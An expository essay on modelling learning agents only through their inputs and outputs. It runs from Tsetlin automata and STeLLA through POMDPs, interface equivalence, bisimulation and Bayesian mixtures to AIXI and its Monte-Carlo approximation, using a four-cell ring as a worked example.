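# Modelling a Learning Agent's World Only Through Its Inputs and Outputs

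## What passes between a learning automaton and its world?

A learning automaton is a machine that repeatedly receives a fixed-length list of numbers, updates an internal state and emits another fixed-length list. Its outputs change with experience. Its world, or environment, is everything that determines its next input, given what it has done so far. According to *Learning Automata* (Narendra and Thathachar, 1974), the first models of this kind came from mathematical psychology. There the automaton stood for the animal or person in an experiment, and the environment for whatever the experimenter controlled. Control engineers later treated the automaton as a controller and the environment as the rest of the system. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, uses the same model and usually calls the automaton an agent.

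An engineer can specify the machine completely without specifying the laws that turn its outputs into its next inputs. The machine and its world need only share an interface, which consists of the set of possible input lists and the set of possible output lists.

### One turn of the loop

Time runs in steps, t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t an input x(t) arrives, and the automaton does two things with it:

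s(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t))

y(t) = G(s(t))

F combines the old internal state with the new input to give the new internal state, and G reads the output off that state. Then the world moves, from its own state w(t) to the next, and a new input appears:

w(t+1) = T(w(t), y(t))

x(t+1) = O(w(t+1))

T is the law of the world, and O determines how much of the world's state reaches the automaton. Either may give probabilities instead of a single result.

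The designer writes F, G and a payoff function u(x, s), which defines what counts as doing well by assigning a number to the current input and internal state. Whether that number belongs inside the machine or should come from the world is a question for later. Nobody has to write T and O to build the automaton.

The automaton learns through changes in its internal state s, while F stays fixed. The state holds everything the automaton stores from one step to the next, including any weights, counts or tables that experience has altered, and F is the rule for altering them. The automaton's last output doesn't have to be a separate input to F, because y(t−1) = G(s(t−1)).

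A very small world makes this concrete. Four cells, numbered 0 to 3, form a ring, and only cell 0 is lit. Output 1 moves the automaton one cell forward and output 0 leaves it where it is. The input is a single bit: 1 for lit, 0 for dark. So T(w, y) is w + y, counted round the ring, and O(w) is 1 if w = 0 and otherwise 0. Here are six steps, starting in the light:

| Step t | Cell w(t), hidden from the automaton | Input x(t) | Output y(t) |
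|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two right-hand columns are the history, which is all that passes between the automaton and its world. At steps 2 and 5 the input is 0 and the output is 1, yet the next input is dark after step 2 and lit after step 5. No rule based only on the current input and output can predict both cases, because the input is the same in cells 1, 2 and 3.

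Internal state can supply the information missing from the current input. F can keep a count that resets to 0 whenever the input is 1 and otherwise grows by the last output. Over the six steps the count runs 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 0, which matches the hidden column. If the automaton starts in a dark cell, the count is useless until the automaton first reaches the light. Whoever wrote this counter already knew about the ring, whereas a learning automaton would have to arrive at something equivalent from the history alone.

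### When the input is a verdict

The classical learning automaton has a much poorer input than even the ring's one bit, because its bit only grades the automaton's action and describes nothing. Narendra and Thathachar illustrate this with a student and an unreliable teacher. The student picks one of several answers, and the teacher replies "right" or "wrong" at random, so any answer may draw either reply. The student can learn the correct answer only because it draws "wrong" least often.

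The automaton has r possible actions, and its input is 0 for no penalty or 1 for a penalty. The world is a list of penalty probabilities c₁, c₂, …, c_r, one for each action. In the basic case, these probabilities never change, whatever the automaton does. Narendra and Thathachar also allow inputs with several values, or any value between 0 and 1, but these are finer grades of the last action and still don't describe a situation.

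The idea goes back to the Soviet mathematician M. L. Tsetlin, who introduced automata operating in unknown random environments in 1961 (Baba, 1983, *Learning Behaviors of Stochastic Automata and Some Applications*). Tsetlin's machines were deterministic. The best-known one has two actions and a row of 2N internal states, with one action attached to each half of the row. A reward moves the automaton deeper into its current half, and a penalty moves it towards the middle, where a further penalty switches it to the other action. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore report in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that this machine comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance as N grows, though Baba attaches "some conditions" to Tsetlin's optimality results.

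Later designs replaced the row of states with a list of probabilities, one for each action, which the automaton adjusts after every reply. The simplest rule of this sort is linear reward-inaction. If the chosen action i escapes a penalty, then

pᵢ becomes pᵢ + a(1 − pᵢ), and every other pⱼ becomes (1 − a)pⱼ.

A penalty leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, suppose there are two actions, each with probability 0.5, and a = 0.1. If action 1 is selected and succeeds, p₁ rises to 0.55, and a second success raises it to 0.595. If action 2 is then selected at random and also succeeds, p₁ falls to 0.9 × 0.595 = 0.5355.

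An automaton can incur fewer penalties by ignoring failures. Suppose its two actions have penalty probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, it is penalized on 40% of steps. The linear reward-penalty rule also shifts probability away from an action that fails. With equal step sizes for success and failure, p₁, the probability of choosing the first action, averages 0.75 in the long run, where p₁c₁ = p₂c₂ and the expected changes cancel. The automaton is then penalized on 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 30% of steps, which is better than the coin toss but still well above the attainable 20%. Reward-inaction, which ignores failures, can get as close to 20% as one likes if the step size a is small enough.

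The rule cannot guarantee 20%. A lucky run for the worse action can push that action's probability so close to 1 that the better action is never tried again. Early papers, including one by Narendra and Shapiro, had claimed full optimality for the rule, but the 1974 survey withdrew the claim. A small step size also slows learning. In simulations in *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models* (Narendra, Mukhopadyhay and Wang, 2015), the rule with a = 0.015 took about 500 steps to settle between two actions and about 2,000 among ten.

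On the ring, such an automaton would treat light as "no penalty". Its internal state is a pair of probabilities, one for staying and one for stepping. It may settle permanently on stepping, and then it meets the light one step in four. The rule "stay if lit, step if dark" is better, but those two probabilities cannot represent it, because the rule uses the bit as information about where the automaton is.

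### STeLLA's lights and buttons

Eight years before that survey, the name "learning automaton" was already in use for a machine whose input did describe something. The machine was STeLLA, short for Standard Telecommunication Laboratories Learning Automaton, after the laboratory in Harlow, Essex, where John Andreae began the work in 1961. *An Introductory Description of the STeLLA Learning Machine* (Andreae and Gaines, 1966) explains its task by imagining a person in front of a row of lights, each on or off. Below the lights are a row of push-buttons, which the person can press one at a time in any order, and a single reward light. With only these lights and buttons, the person has to make the reward light flash as often as possible.

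They called this formulation "intentionally unspecific", and meant it to cover worlds that are linear or non-linear, continuous or discrete, random or deterministic. In the loop's notation, x(t) is the row of lights plus the reward light, y(t) is the button, and T and O are whatever is behind the panel. On Cyberneticzoo's page *1962-6 – "STeLLA" Cybernetic Tortoise*, Andreae describes what he used for T and O in practice. He wrote "world programs" that changed the lights in response to the buttons, and when STeLLA could cope with one, he wrote a harder one.

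Peter Joyce also built much of a physical version, a mechanical tortoise whose "brain", an array of post-office relays, was too large for it to carry and had to control it by radio. The relays proved unreliable. Andreae and Gaines abandoned the construction, remarking that a finished machine would only "remind us of what we had once thought interesting", and continued with computer simulation.

Four strategies governed STeLLA's behaviour. One was the search strategy, which was to press buttons at random unless it had information to the contrary. Andreae and Gaines had simulated a cleverer search strategy and concluded that the extra storage and decision time would cancel any gain.

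The path strategy was based on the assumption that the same action in a similar situation is likely to have a similar result. When STeLLA received a reward, it stored the last pattern of lights together with the button it had pressed. When that pattern returned, it pressed the same button and also stored the pattern and button that had come just before, so paths grew backwards from the reward one step at a time. Each step had a weight that estimated how often it succeeded, and STeLLA used these weights to compute an "expectation" of reaching reward. A step counted as a success only if it raised the expectation, which kept the machine from going round a loop forever.

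Generalization rested on the assumption that two situations are more similar the more they have in common. With a fixed threshold of fewer than four differing digits, 1010010111 would count as similar to 0010011110, which differs in three digits, but not to 1101001011, which differs in six. STeLLA went further and gave each digit of each stored pattern its own weight. A digit's weight fell when ignoring a mismatch there led to success and rose when it led to failure.

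STeLLA's predictions were based on the assumption that frequent and recent events were the most likely to happen again. For every button, it kept estimates of which lights would be on after a press, given which were on before. When it met an unfamiliar pattern, it used these estimates to look ahead for a route to a stored path. The authors acknowledged that this predictor left much to be desired.

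Although the task is unspecific, each strategy assumes something about T and O. In a world where near-identical patterns call for opposite buttons, the generalization strategy would start by making mistakes and have to unlearn them digit by digit. Random search needs a world in which every state can eventually lead to every other. Gaines and Andreae (1966), in *A Learning Machine in the Context of the General Control Problem*, give this as the only requirement on the world, which must be a "strongly-connected stochastic automaton". The ring meets this requirement, but a world containing a pit with no way out does not.

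STeLLA's test world was a simulated car travelling at 30 mph on a straight road 40 feet wide. STeLLA could set the wheel left, right or centre. Every 200 milliseconds it received ten bits, five for the car's position across the road and five for its angle. The reward bit came on when the car was within 5 feet of the centre line and within 11 degrees of straight. The simulation added camber, random skids and a rebound from the kerb. Random search took 40 actions on average, or 8 seconds of driving, to reach the first reward. In a later run, after about 770 actions, nearly all the decisions on the way to the centre of the road came from stored pattern-and-button pairs.

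The car's position and angle vary continuously, but ten bits can only divide them into a grid. Many different situations of the car therefore produce the same pattern of lights, and the same steering action can lead from that pattern to different next patterns. The ring's dark cells presented the same problem. Andreae and Gaines dealt with it by postulating that the pattern of lights indexes the states of the world adequately for the task, if not completely.

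Adequacy depends on the task as well as on the world. One bit cannot tell the ring's four cells apart, but it is adequate if the reward comes in the lit cell, because "stay if lit, step if dark" is then the best possible policy (a policy is the rule by which the automaton chooses its outputs). If the reward moves to cell 2 and the lamp stays where it is, the bit is no longer adequate, because the automaton would have to step in cell 1 and stay in cell 2, and it receives the same pattern in both.

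Andreae later described STeLLA's reliance on the current input alone as its main limitation. Steering worked because the last input was enough for every decision. But if the machine was taught "two times two equals four" and then "three times two equals six", the input "equals" did not indicate whether "four" or "six" should come next. He and his students eventually replaced STeLLA with PURR-PUSS, which chose its actions from the recent past as well as the current pattern.

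The designers also helped the machine from outside, through the way they coded its inputs. Gaines and Andreae fed position and angle to STeLLA in a Gray code, in which neighbouring values differ by a single bit, because that suited its measure of similarity. In the conference discussion, Gaines said more generally that a commercial learning machine would be a "black-box" with inputs, outputs, a reward channel and no initial information about any task. The engineer would then use knowledge of the plant to code the machine's signals, set it a graded series of tasks and prime it with rough strategies.

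### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning now has standard names for the two situations that STeLLA's postulate did not distinguish. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function over states and actions. Earlier states and actions do not affect those probabilities, and the agent receives the state itself as its input.

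A partially observable Markov decision process has the same parts, except that the agent's input is only a function of the state, possibly a random one, so different states can produce the same input. The agent may then need to base its choices on the history, or on a summary of it kept in its internal state.

The ring is a Markov decision process if the input is the cell's number, and a partially observable one if the input is the single bit. Both definitions include the transition probabilities, the T of the loop, as part of the problem, but the machine need not contain them. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a family of "model-free" methods that learn which action to take in each state without estimating T.

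## Why can the world's laws be left unstated?

A model-free method does not need T because T and O affect the automaton only through the inputs they produce. One function describes this effect completely by giving the probability of every possible next input after each history and output. Two worlds with the same function affect the automaton in the same way, even if their states and laws are very different.

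### Summing over the hidden states

Let h = x(1), y(1), x(2), …, y(t−1), x(t) be the history up to the latest input. Let T(w′ | w, y) be the probability that output y takes the world from state w to state w′, and let O(x | w′) be the probability that state w′ produces input x. In a deterministic world these probabilities are all 0 or 1.

Someone who knew both laws could predict the next input by keeping a belief b(w), the probability that the world is now in state w given the history. If the automaton emits y, the probability that x comes next is

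e(x | h, y) = Σ O(x | w′) T(w′ | w, y) b(w), summed over all w and w′.

Once x has arrived, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(w′) = O(x | w′) Σ T(w′ | w, y) b(w) / e(x | h, y), summed over all w.

*From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (LaValle, Center and colleagues, 2023) sets out the same two steps for an agent that carries a model of its surroundings. The belief depends only on the history, the two laws and the starting belief. After the summation, e contains no hidden state.

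Suppose the automaton starts in a random cell of the four-cell ring with one lamp, and its first input is dark. It is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 3, so a step forward brings light with probability 1/3. If the input is dark again, the automaton must be in cell 2 or 3, and the next step brings light with probability 1/2. If that input is also dark, the automaton is in cell 3, and the next step is certain to bring light. Both laws are deterministic and the latest input and output are the same each time, but e gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1 because the histories differ. When the starting probabilities are unknown, LaValle and colleagues instead keep a set of possible states, which here shrinks from {1, 2, 3} to {2, 3} to {3}.

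Conversely, any function e can be produced by at least one T and O. A clumsy but sufficient construction takes the entire history as the world's "state". T appends the latest output and a new input drawn with the probabilities in e, and O reads off that input.

### Environments as functions of histories

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts from this function and never introduces a hidden state. It defines an interface as a pair of finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, each with at least two members. A set of fixed-length lists of numbers is finite if each number has limited precision, as in any digital machine. An environment relative to that interface is a function from histories ending in an action to probabilities over observations. An agent is a function from histories ending in an observation to probabilities over actions.

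The interface comes from *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021), which describes an agent at a computer terminal. Its outputs are keystrokes and mouse movements, its inputs are pixels, and its environment is the World Wide Web. Nobody could write down the states of the Web, but the function is still well defined.

Dong and colleagues give a smaller example of a service station where the agent chooses fast or slow service and observes arrivals and departures. Slow service damages the station's reputation, so the rate of new arrivals depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. A conventional T would need a state that stores those times. In the history form, the probability of an arrival depends on earlier inputs and outputs, with no mention of reputation. In simulation, a learning agent with no account of reputation eventually earned more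 than the policy of always serving slowly.

Abel and colleagues remark that agents and environments are symmetric under these definitions. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The ring, for instance, receives steps and emits light or dark. The two sides differ in that the designer has to write only the agent.

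What to sum over depends on what one wants to describe. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, also treat the world as a black box for the controller, but they want to describe how a robot's body moves. They therefore sum over the inputs and outputs and keep the world's states. They treat two controllers as equivalent if both produce the same movement, whatever signals the controllers exchange with the body.

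### A ring that is also a switch

Suppose cells 0 and 2 of the ring are lit and cells 1 and 3 are dark. A second world consists of a switch that is either on or off. Output 1 toggles the switch, output 0 leaves it alone, and the input is 1 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off. If the ring starts in cell 0 and the switch starts on, the input in both worlds is 1 whenever the automaton has emitted an even number of 1s so far, and 0 otherwise. Every sequence of outputs therefore produces the same inputs in both worlds, although one has four places arranged in a circle and the other has no places.

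Worlds like these are interface-equivalent, meaning they give the same probabilities of inputs after every possible sequence of outputs. If e₁ and e₂ are the functions e for two such worlds, then the first input has the same probabilities in both worlds, and e₁(x | h, y) = e₂(x | h, y) for every output y and every history h that can occur.

No policy can behave differently in two such worlds. To prove this, let the policy π(y | h) be the probability that the automaton emits y after history h. Every automaton has such a policy, even one that learns, because its internal state is determined by its starting state, the inputs it has received and any random draws it makes.

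The proof goes by induction on the length of the history. The shortest history is x(1) alone, which has the same probability in both worlds by definition. Suppose that every history with t inputs has the same probability in both. In world i, the probability of such a history h followed by output y and input x is

Pᵢ(h, y, x) = Pᵢ(h) π(y | h) eᵢ(x | h, y).

The first factor is equal in the two worlds by assumption. The second comes from the automaton, which is the same in both. The third is equal because the worlds are interface-equivalent. If h cannot occur, both products are zero. So every history with t + 1 inputs also has the same probability in both worlds, and the result holds for histories of every length.

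Since x(t) and s(t) depend only on the history, so does the payoff u(x(t), s(t)), and its expected value is the sum over histories h of P(h) times the payoff after h. (If the automaton makes random draws, use the average payoff over those draws, whose probabilities given h don't depend on the world.) Two worlds that give each history the same probability therefore give the same expected payoff at every step and the same expected total, so a policy that is best in one is best in the other. The automaton also learns at the same rate in both, because its learning depends only on the history and its own random draws.

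Unlike the result about histories, the result about payoff requires the payoff to depend only on inputs and internal state. Suppose a designer awards 1 point for each step spent in cell 0. Take two copies of the ring with two lamps, and start one in cell 0 and the other in cell 2. The copies are interface-equivalent, so an automaton that always stays put has identical histories in both, but it earns 1 point per step in the first and nothing in the second. Dong and colleagues meet the requirement by making reward a function of the history, the action and the next observation. It is harder to determine whether such a function can capture a goal about hidden states.

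### Moore's experiments

The original ring, with a lamp only in cell 0, is not equivalent to the switch. It takes two steps to show the difference.

| Outputs so far | Input from the switch | Input from the ring, cells 0 and 2 lit | Input from the ring, only cell 0 lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

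In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore described an experimenter who has a machine in a closed box. The experimenter chooses the input signals, records the output signals and tries to infer the machine's internal states. Here the world is the machine, and the automaton takes the experimenter's role.

A simple algorithm finds which states of a deterministic machine no experiment can tell apart. It groups the states by the signal they give, then splits any group whose members move into different groups after the same action, and repeats this until no group splits. With one lamp, the ring starts as {0} and {1, 2, 3}. A step takes cell 3 into the light but takes cells 1 and 2 into the dark, so cell 3 splits off. The next round separates 2 from 1, because a step from 2 leads to 3, and each cell is then in its own group. With two lamps, the starting groups are {0,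 2} and {1, 3}. A step takes every member of one group into the other, so neither group splits, and the two groups behave exactly like "on" and "off".

*Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes a passage by Sangiorgi that traces this sort of minimization to Huffman in 1954 and Moore in 1956 and relates it to the later idea of bisimulation. A bisimulation pairs up the states of two systems so that any move from one member of a pair has a matching move from the other, and the two moves lead to states that are also paired. If paired states must also give the same signal, cells 0 and 2 pair with "on", and cells 1 and 3 with "off". Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, distinguish this from an isomorphism, which matches states one to one. The ring and the switch cannot be isomorphic, because the ring has four cells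 and the switch has only two positions. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) proves that two domains with the same observable traces have a bisimulation between them if each action has a single result in each state. Without that condition, two domains can share all their traces and still have no bisimulation.

Moore also proved that after any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. For example, a switch that burns out on its thousandth toggle looks like an ordinary switch for 999 toggles. An automaton is therefore always ignorant in two ways. More experience might reveal the faulty switch, but no amount of experience will distinguish the switch from the ring with two lamps.

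One can also build the states from the histories, without starting from a description of the world. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines a canonical model in which two histories lead to the same state if they give the same probabilities of future observations under all future actions. The ring with two lamps then has two states, depending on whether the latest input was lit or dark. The ring with one lamp, started in the light, has four, which are the values 0 to 3 of the counter that tracked the hidden cell earlier.

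Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, put all such predictions into a matrix with a row for each history and a column for each possible future experiment. The rank of this matrix is the number of linearly independent rows. According to *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014), a partially observable Markov decision process needs at least that many hidden states to reproduce the predictions. The rank is 2 for the switch and for the ring with two lamps, and 4 for the ring with one lamp. So the function e does constrain the world behind it by setting a minimum number of hidden states for a model of this type, but it sets no maximum.

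### The distinctions an agent can draw

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the aspects of the world that an animal perceives and affects, as opposed to the surroundings that an outside observer sees. Ay and Löhr (2018), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, define the word mathematically. They call two world states sensorily equivalent if any given sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities of sensor values from either state. Equivalent states form a class. A distinction is a set of states that contains all or none of the states in each class, and the *Umwelt* is the collection of all distinctions.

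On the ring with two lamps, the classes are {0, 2} and {1, 3}. The automaton can distinguish lit cells from dark ones, but it cannot tell cell 0 from cell 2. With one lamp, every cell forms its own class, so any set of cells is a distinction, 16 in all, and adding the second lamp therefore shrinks the *Umwelt*. Movement matters as much as the sensor. If the automaton could emit only 0, the ring with one lamp would have just the classes {0} and {1, 2, 3}. The definition covers distinctions that are possible in principle, but a particular automaton may have too little internal state to use them.

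In random worlds, unlike the rings, grouping states by where they lead can separate states that the agent cannot tell apart. Ay and Löhr give an example in which the agent can only watch. State 1 gives a fair coin toss as input, and the world then moves at random to state 2, which always gives 0, or to state 3, which always gives 1. From either it goes to state 4, where it stays and every input is a fair toss. An agent that starts in state 1 therefore receives one fair toss after another, just as it would from state 4. But the grouping keeps 1 and 4 apart, because states 2 and 3 differ from 4.

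The agent could never discover that difference, and a law that moves state 1 straight to state 4 removes it without changing the probabilities of the inputs. Ay and Löhr prove that a replacement law using only the agent's own distinctions always exists under certain compactness and continuity conditions, which every world with finitely many states meets. They call any law that preserves these probabilities a perfect model of what the agent could observe, though it may be wrong about everything else.

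### Replacing a world by matching its inputs

Virtual reality makes practical use of this freedom. LaValle and colleagues describe it as one agent, the producer, changing the surroundings of another, the receiver, to change what the receiver perceives. They separate the universe's states and laws from those in the receiver's own model. In their account, an illusion arises when the receiver's state is plausible under that model but does not correspond to the universe.

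Unlike a film, which shows the same pictures whichever way the viewer turns, a virtual-reality headset has to track the wearer's head and adjust the pictures, because in the world it imitates the wearer's next input depends on their last output. To replace that world completely, the headset would have to reproduce the whole function e, including the inputs that would follow head movements the wearer never makes. No headset does this for a person, because the wearer can feel its weight.

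The inputs must also be consistent with one another. In one of their examples, a receiver works out its position from its distances to radio towers, which it estimates from signal strength. At distance 2 from a tower that transmits at strength 1, it measures 1/4. If the producer raises the transmission to 2, the receiver measures 1/2 and computes a distance of √2. The producer can fake any distance to a single tower, but with three towers, a small change to one means that the three circles of possible positions no longer share a point, so no position fits the measurements. The producer would have to change the towers together so that the measurements match some position the receiver could have occupied.

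### What "open" can mean

To call the laws of an automaton's world "open" can mean four different things, and the argument does not support them equally.

The program can leave out the world's laws because F, G and u are defined without T or O as components. This is a weak claim, since a designer can still use knowledge of the world to shape F, as in the ring's counter.

The laws may vary across a class of worlds. A policy gives output probabilities for every history, so the same automaton can run in any environment with the same interface. The definitions don't guarantee that it will succeed there. STeLLA's random search, for example, needed a world without traps. Dong and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for every environment, but their agent needs more time to compete with policies that take longer to evaluate. The guarantee also allows a lasting loss that depends on how badly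 the agent's internal states summarize the history.

The laws may be undetermined between equivalent worlds, because the induction shows that no policy, however long it runs, can produce evidence for one world over the other. This applies only to worlds with the same function e. The ring with one lamp has a different e, and two steps are enough to rule it out.

Finally, the argument does not show that the automaton can revise its own description of the laws. The reward-inaction automaton fits every definition above but stores only the probabilities of its actions, so it has no description to revise. Revision needs a world model in the internal state and a rule in F that corrects it from experience, and how well such a rule can learn is a separate problem. Even a machine with both could use its history only to choose between worlds that differ in e. No input could favour the switch over the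 ring with two lamps, or the reverse, so a machine that abandoned the ring for the switch would have to do so because of a preference for fewer states, built into F or the starting state.

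## How can it learn to predict a world it was told nothing about?

Someone who knows a world's laws can use Bayes' rule to track its hidden state. An automaton that doesn't know the laws can use the same rule to track which laws hold, if it starts with a list of candidate laws.

Suppose the designer supplies a list of candidate worlds, each in the form of its function e, and a prior weight w for each, with the weights adding up to 1. After history h and output y, the automaton predicts input x with probability

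ξ(x | h, y) = Σ wᵢ eᵢ(x | h, y), summed over the candidates i.

When x arrives, the automaton multiplies each weight by that candidate's probability for x, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) call ξ a mixture environment model in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*.

Suppose the candidates are the switch and the four-cell ring with one lamp. Both start lit, each has a prior weight of 1/2, and every input bit has a probability of 0.1 of flipping on its way to the automaton. The automaton emits 1 twice and receives dark, then lit. If the world is the switch, it went off and then on again, so neither bit flipped, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the world is the ring, it was in cell 1 and then in cell 2, both dark, so only the second bit flipped, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The switch now has weight 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) =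 0.9.

How fast the automaton learns after that depends on its outputs. If it emits 0, the switch stays on and the ring stays in dark cell 2, so their predictions still differ, and another lit input raises the switch's weight to 81/82 (about 0.99). If it emits 1, both candidates predict dark, so the next input doesn't change the weights. An automaton that emitted only 0 from the start would keep its weights at 1/2 forever, because both worlds would stay lit.

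Veness and colleagues prove a limit on the mixture's errors. The error at each step is the sum, over every possible input, of the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true probability. If the true world is a candidate with prior weight w, the expected total error over all time is at most −ln w, whatever the outputs. Here w is 1/2, so the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the switch is the real world, the second step adds an error of 0.32, because the mixture gives light a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9 and dark 0.5 instead of 0.1. That leaves at most 0.37 for the rest of time. The automaton that emits only 0 makes no errors, although it never learns which world it is in.

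If the true world is not on the list, the limit has an extra term for the misfit of the best candidate, and this term can grow without end. This happens with the switch that burns out on its thousandth toggle if the automaton emits 1 at every step. The two candidates disagree only on every fourth step, when the ring would be in cell 2. Before the burn-out, the inputs on those steps favour the switch. Afterwards everything is dark, so they favour the ring at the same rate. After roughly another thousand steps the weights are even again, and from then on the automaton grows more and more certain of a ring that doesn't exist. It also keeps predicting light on every fourth step, when it usually receives dark.

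### Why outputs are not evidence

The likelihoods 0.81 and 0.09 contain no factor for the automaton's outputs. The full probability of a history does include one, the policy's π(y | h), but it cancels when the two candidates are compared because the automaton would have emitted the same outputs with the same probability in either world.

It doesn't cancel when the outputs come from someone who knew which world they were in. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. But suppose the model chooses a box itself, by sampling from its prediction of the expert's choice, and draws box 1. If it treats this draw as the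 expert's choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, when the correct probability is still 1/2. It would have made the same mistake with box 2 if it had drawn that instead.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry information about what they cause but not about what came before. For an unknown world θ, an action a and the observation o that follows, the weight of θ should be proportional to P(θ) P(o | θ, a). The deluded model also multiplies by P(a | θ), the probability that an expert in world θ would have taken action a.

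Applying the remedy requires some knowledge of cause and effect. If somebody filled the boxes after the choice and always put the prize in the chosen one, then choosing box 1 would determine where the prize is. Reinforcement learning usually avoids the mistake without explicit reference to interventions, because it conditions the prediction on the output, like y in e(x | h, y). The mistake is a risk for models that learn to predict both sides of a recorded interaction and then produce one side themselves.

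*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) had already derived the corrected weights for whole sequences of actions and observations, and a rule for using those weights to choose actions. The rule is a form of Thompson sampling. In effect, the automaton draws one candidate world at random according to the current weights and does what an expert in that world would do.

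### AIXI

A list of two worlds is a strong assumption. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, has a candidate for every world that a computer program can simulate. At step t it takes an action a(t) and then receives an observation o(t) and a reward r(t). It chooses the action by

a(t) = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ [r(t) + … + r(t+m)] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program for a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program. The last sum includes q only if q, when it receives the actions a(1) to a(t+m), prints a particular sequence of observations and rewards. That sequence consists of everything AIXI has received so far, followed by one imagined future. A program that gets any past input wrong drops out of the sum, which is Bayes' rule for worlds without chance. (Veness and colleagues give an equivalent form for random worlds.)

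ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its prior weight, and each additional bit halves it. The square bracket contains the total reward in the imagined future, which extends m steps beyond the current one. To its left, each Σ runs over the observations and rewards that could arrive at one step, and each max runs over the actions available at one step. They alternate because AIXI will choose each later action after receiving the inputs before it. Finally, arg max picks out the first action of the best plan.

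We can use the two-world mixture in place of the sum over programs. After the inputs dark and lit, the two worlds have weights 0.9 and 0.1. Assume that the reward is the input bit and that the automaton looks only one step ahead. Emitting 0 brings light with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, whereas emitting 1 brings it with probability 0.1 in either world, so the automaton emits 0.

If the shortest program for the true world has K bits, the expected total squared error of AIXI's predictions is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy also converges to the true value, but its estimates for policies it doesn't follow need not, just as the automaton that emitted only 0 learned nothing about emitting 1. Veness and colleagues wrote that AIXI would also "proceed to act optimally", but whether it does turned out to depend on the prior.

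Nobody can run AIXI, because finding the programs that reproduce the past means running them, and some never finish. No general procedure can identify those in advance. Planning would be impractical even with a computable mixture. With 4 actions and 16 possible inputs, each step multiplies the number of futures by 64, which gives about 280 trillion after eight steps. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any chosen margin, some computable policy scores within that margin of AIXI, because it could store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table. The proof shows only that such a table exists, since filling it in would require running AIXI.

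### Nine games through a binary channel

Veness and colleagues built a program, MC-AIXI-CTW, that approximates both halves of the formula. It replaces the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, each of which predicts the next bit from some of the most recent bits. An algorithm called context tree weighting averages the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth and gives simpler trees more weight. To choose actions, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some possible futures at random instead of considering them all, and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far.

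The program exchanged nothing but bits with each game. In tic-tac-toe it sent 4 bits for a move and received 18 for the board and 3 for the reward. It had no rules to consult, so it had to learn from penalties that it could not play on an occupied square. Its results on the eight smaller games were close to the best possible:

| Game | Bits sent per step | Bits received per step | Steps of experience | Average reward per step |
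|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2 | 9 | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger behind a door | 2 | 9 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Tiger, with a chair | 2 | 11 | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 2 | 2 | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4 | 21 | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 2 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 1 | 7 | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

The four-cell maze resembles the ring, except that its cells form a row and every observation is the same. The reward is in the third cell, and every move from there leads out of it, so the program can average at most 0.5 per step. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, the program played second against an opponent that played optimally. It could average at most 1/18, or about 0.056. On all eight games it did at least as well as two earlier learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ.

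The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ hidden states, in which the program received only 16 bits of observation per step. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

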